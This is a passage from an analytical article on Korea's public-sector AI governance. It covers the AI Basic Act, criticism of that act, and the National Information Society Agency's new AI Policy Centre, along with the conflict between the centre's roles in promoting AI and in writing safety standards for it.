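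Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection includes AI in its annual plans, and in 2025 the intelligence service began a survey of public AI projects from 2023 to 2027 to update its security guidelines, but neither effort replaces a public register. Gyeonggi Province (2025) announced its own register that July, calling it the first in the country, so a Korean public authority can evidently publish this information while continuing to adopt AI.

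The AI Basic Act has since added binding duties. For "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare and public services, these include risk management and human oversight. Critics disagree about whether the act does too much or too little:

- 양 (2025), in *Significance, Contents, and Limitations of the Korean Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence*, finds that it leans towards promoting industry and contains nothing on AI in social security.
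- Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omar (2025), writing for the US think tank ITIF, argue that its reporting duties add paperwork without making companies much more accountable, and could weaken the parts of the law that promote AI.

Both are criticisms of Korean policy as a whole, not of Hwang or NIA. Both could be right, because a law can burden companies with reports and still give little protection to someone whom a welfare system has wrongly refused.

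Clearer guidance has been the more popular idea since he left. In July 2026 the privacy regulator, PIPC (2026), published guidelines on protecting personal data in public AX and presented them as a way to support adoption. Bizhankook (2026) reported that security and accountability were as prominent as the technology in discussions at a public AI exhibition that NIA and the interior ministry hosted in June. Hwang was probably right that uncertainty about responsibility slows useful projects. There is much less evidence that safety rules were too strict, and he is not known to have named a good project that one of them stopped.

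### Promoting AI and writing its safety guidance

NIA's role as an AI policy centre raises a further question, because the centre both promotes AI and helps to set standards for it. DigitalToday's report on the New Year's address says the agency had already received the designation under the AI Basic Act's enforcement decree. But the act had not yet taken effect, and the government was collecting comments on a draft of the decree until 22 December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The formal designation came on 29 April 2026, four weeks after Hwang left, according to 한 (2026), in *[현장] AI G3 이끌 싱크탱크 첫발…NIA '인공지능정책센터' 출범*.

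The government most likely chose NIA under Hwang and completed the formalities under Kim. In his inaugural address on 1 April, Kim was already promising to carry out the centre's duties, Asia Economy reported. The centre opened at NIA's Seoul office on 30 June. Hwang can take some credit for NIA winning the role, but not for what the centre has done since it opened.

The centre has 59 staff in five teams. They help the government plan AI projects across the public sector and estimate their budgets, help prepare standards for safe use, and support the system for deciding which AI counts as high-impact. According to 강 (2026), in *인공지능정책센터 출범…AI 정책·기술 지원 맡는다*, they will also repeatedly measure how the spread of AI affects the economy, jobs, industry, safety and inclusion. This is the closest NIA has come to the forecasting Hwang proposed at the seminar on social problems, although much of the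 work is measuring changes that have already happened.

An agency that helps design a programme has a reason to write standards the programme can meet, and to play down any harm it later finds. NIA's budget under Hwang also suggests that policy support was a lower priority than infrastructure and promoting use. Policy support received about 3% of the AI money he announced in 2024, while the other two received nearly all the rest. This is weak evidence, since writing guidance costs far less than building infrastructure.

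There is no known published criticism of NIA on this point, and no direct reply from Hwang. The closest criticism is broader. In *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, the Korean office of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, describes government AI policy as centred on speed and competitiveness, and asks whether citizens and workers have a meaningful say. NIA's seminar on social problems did include people affected by them, but its co-hosts were an industrial intelligence association and an IT service society.

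Ko gave something like NIA's answer in his 2025 interview with the World Bank, where he described the agency's aim as the "co-evolution of technology and society", with policy developing alongside practical projects. The argument is reasonable, because people who have worked on real projects know which risks come up and which instructions officials will ignore. A separate body might write careful guidance that nobody can follow.

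The division of duties in Korea also limits the danger. The AI Basic Act, as published by the Ministry of Science and ICT, covers the policy centre and the AI Safety Institute in separate articles. The Safety Institute carries out safety assessments, another research institute assesses the ethical effects of AI services each year, and the privacy regulator and intelligence service write their own guidance. NIA's advice is therefore not the only check on a public AI system. But these bodies are all part of the state, which has made rapid adoption a national goal.

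The centre's work on international rankings creates a similar but smaller conflict. In April 2024, Stanford University's AI institute reported that no Korean company had developed a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can build on. The science ministry disputed this with a list of Korean examples, and Hwang promised that NIA would give ranking organisations accurate information to ensure "proper evaluation". The policy centre now plans to supply data to Stanford's index and others. Correcting factual mistakes is reasonable, but the same office will be helping Korea look strong in AI and measuring the harm AI does there. A good test of the centre's independence will be whether it publishes unfavourable findings about projects that NIA helped to plan.
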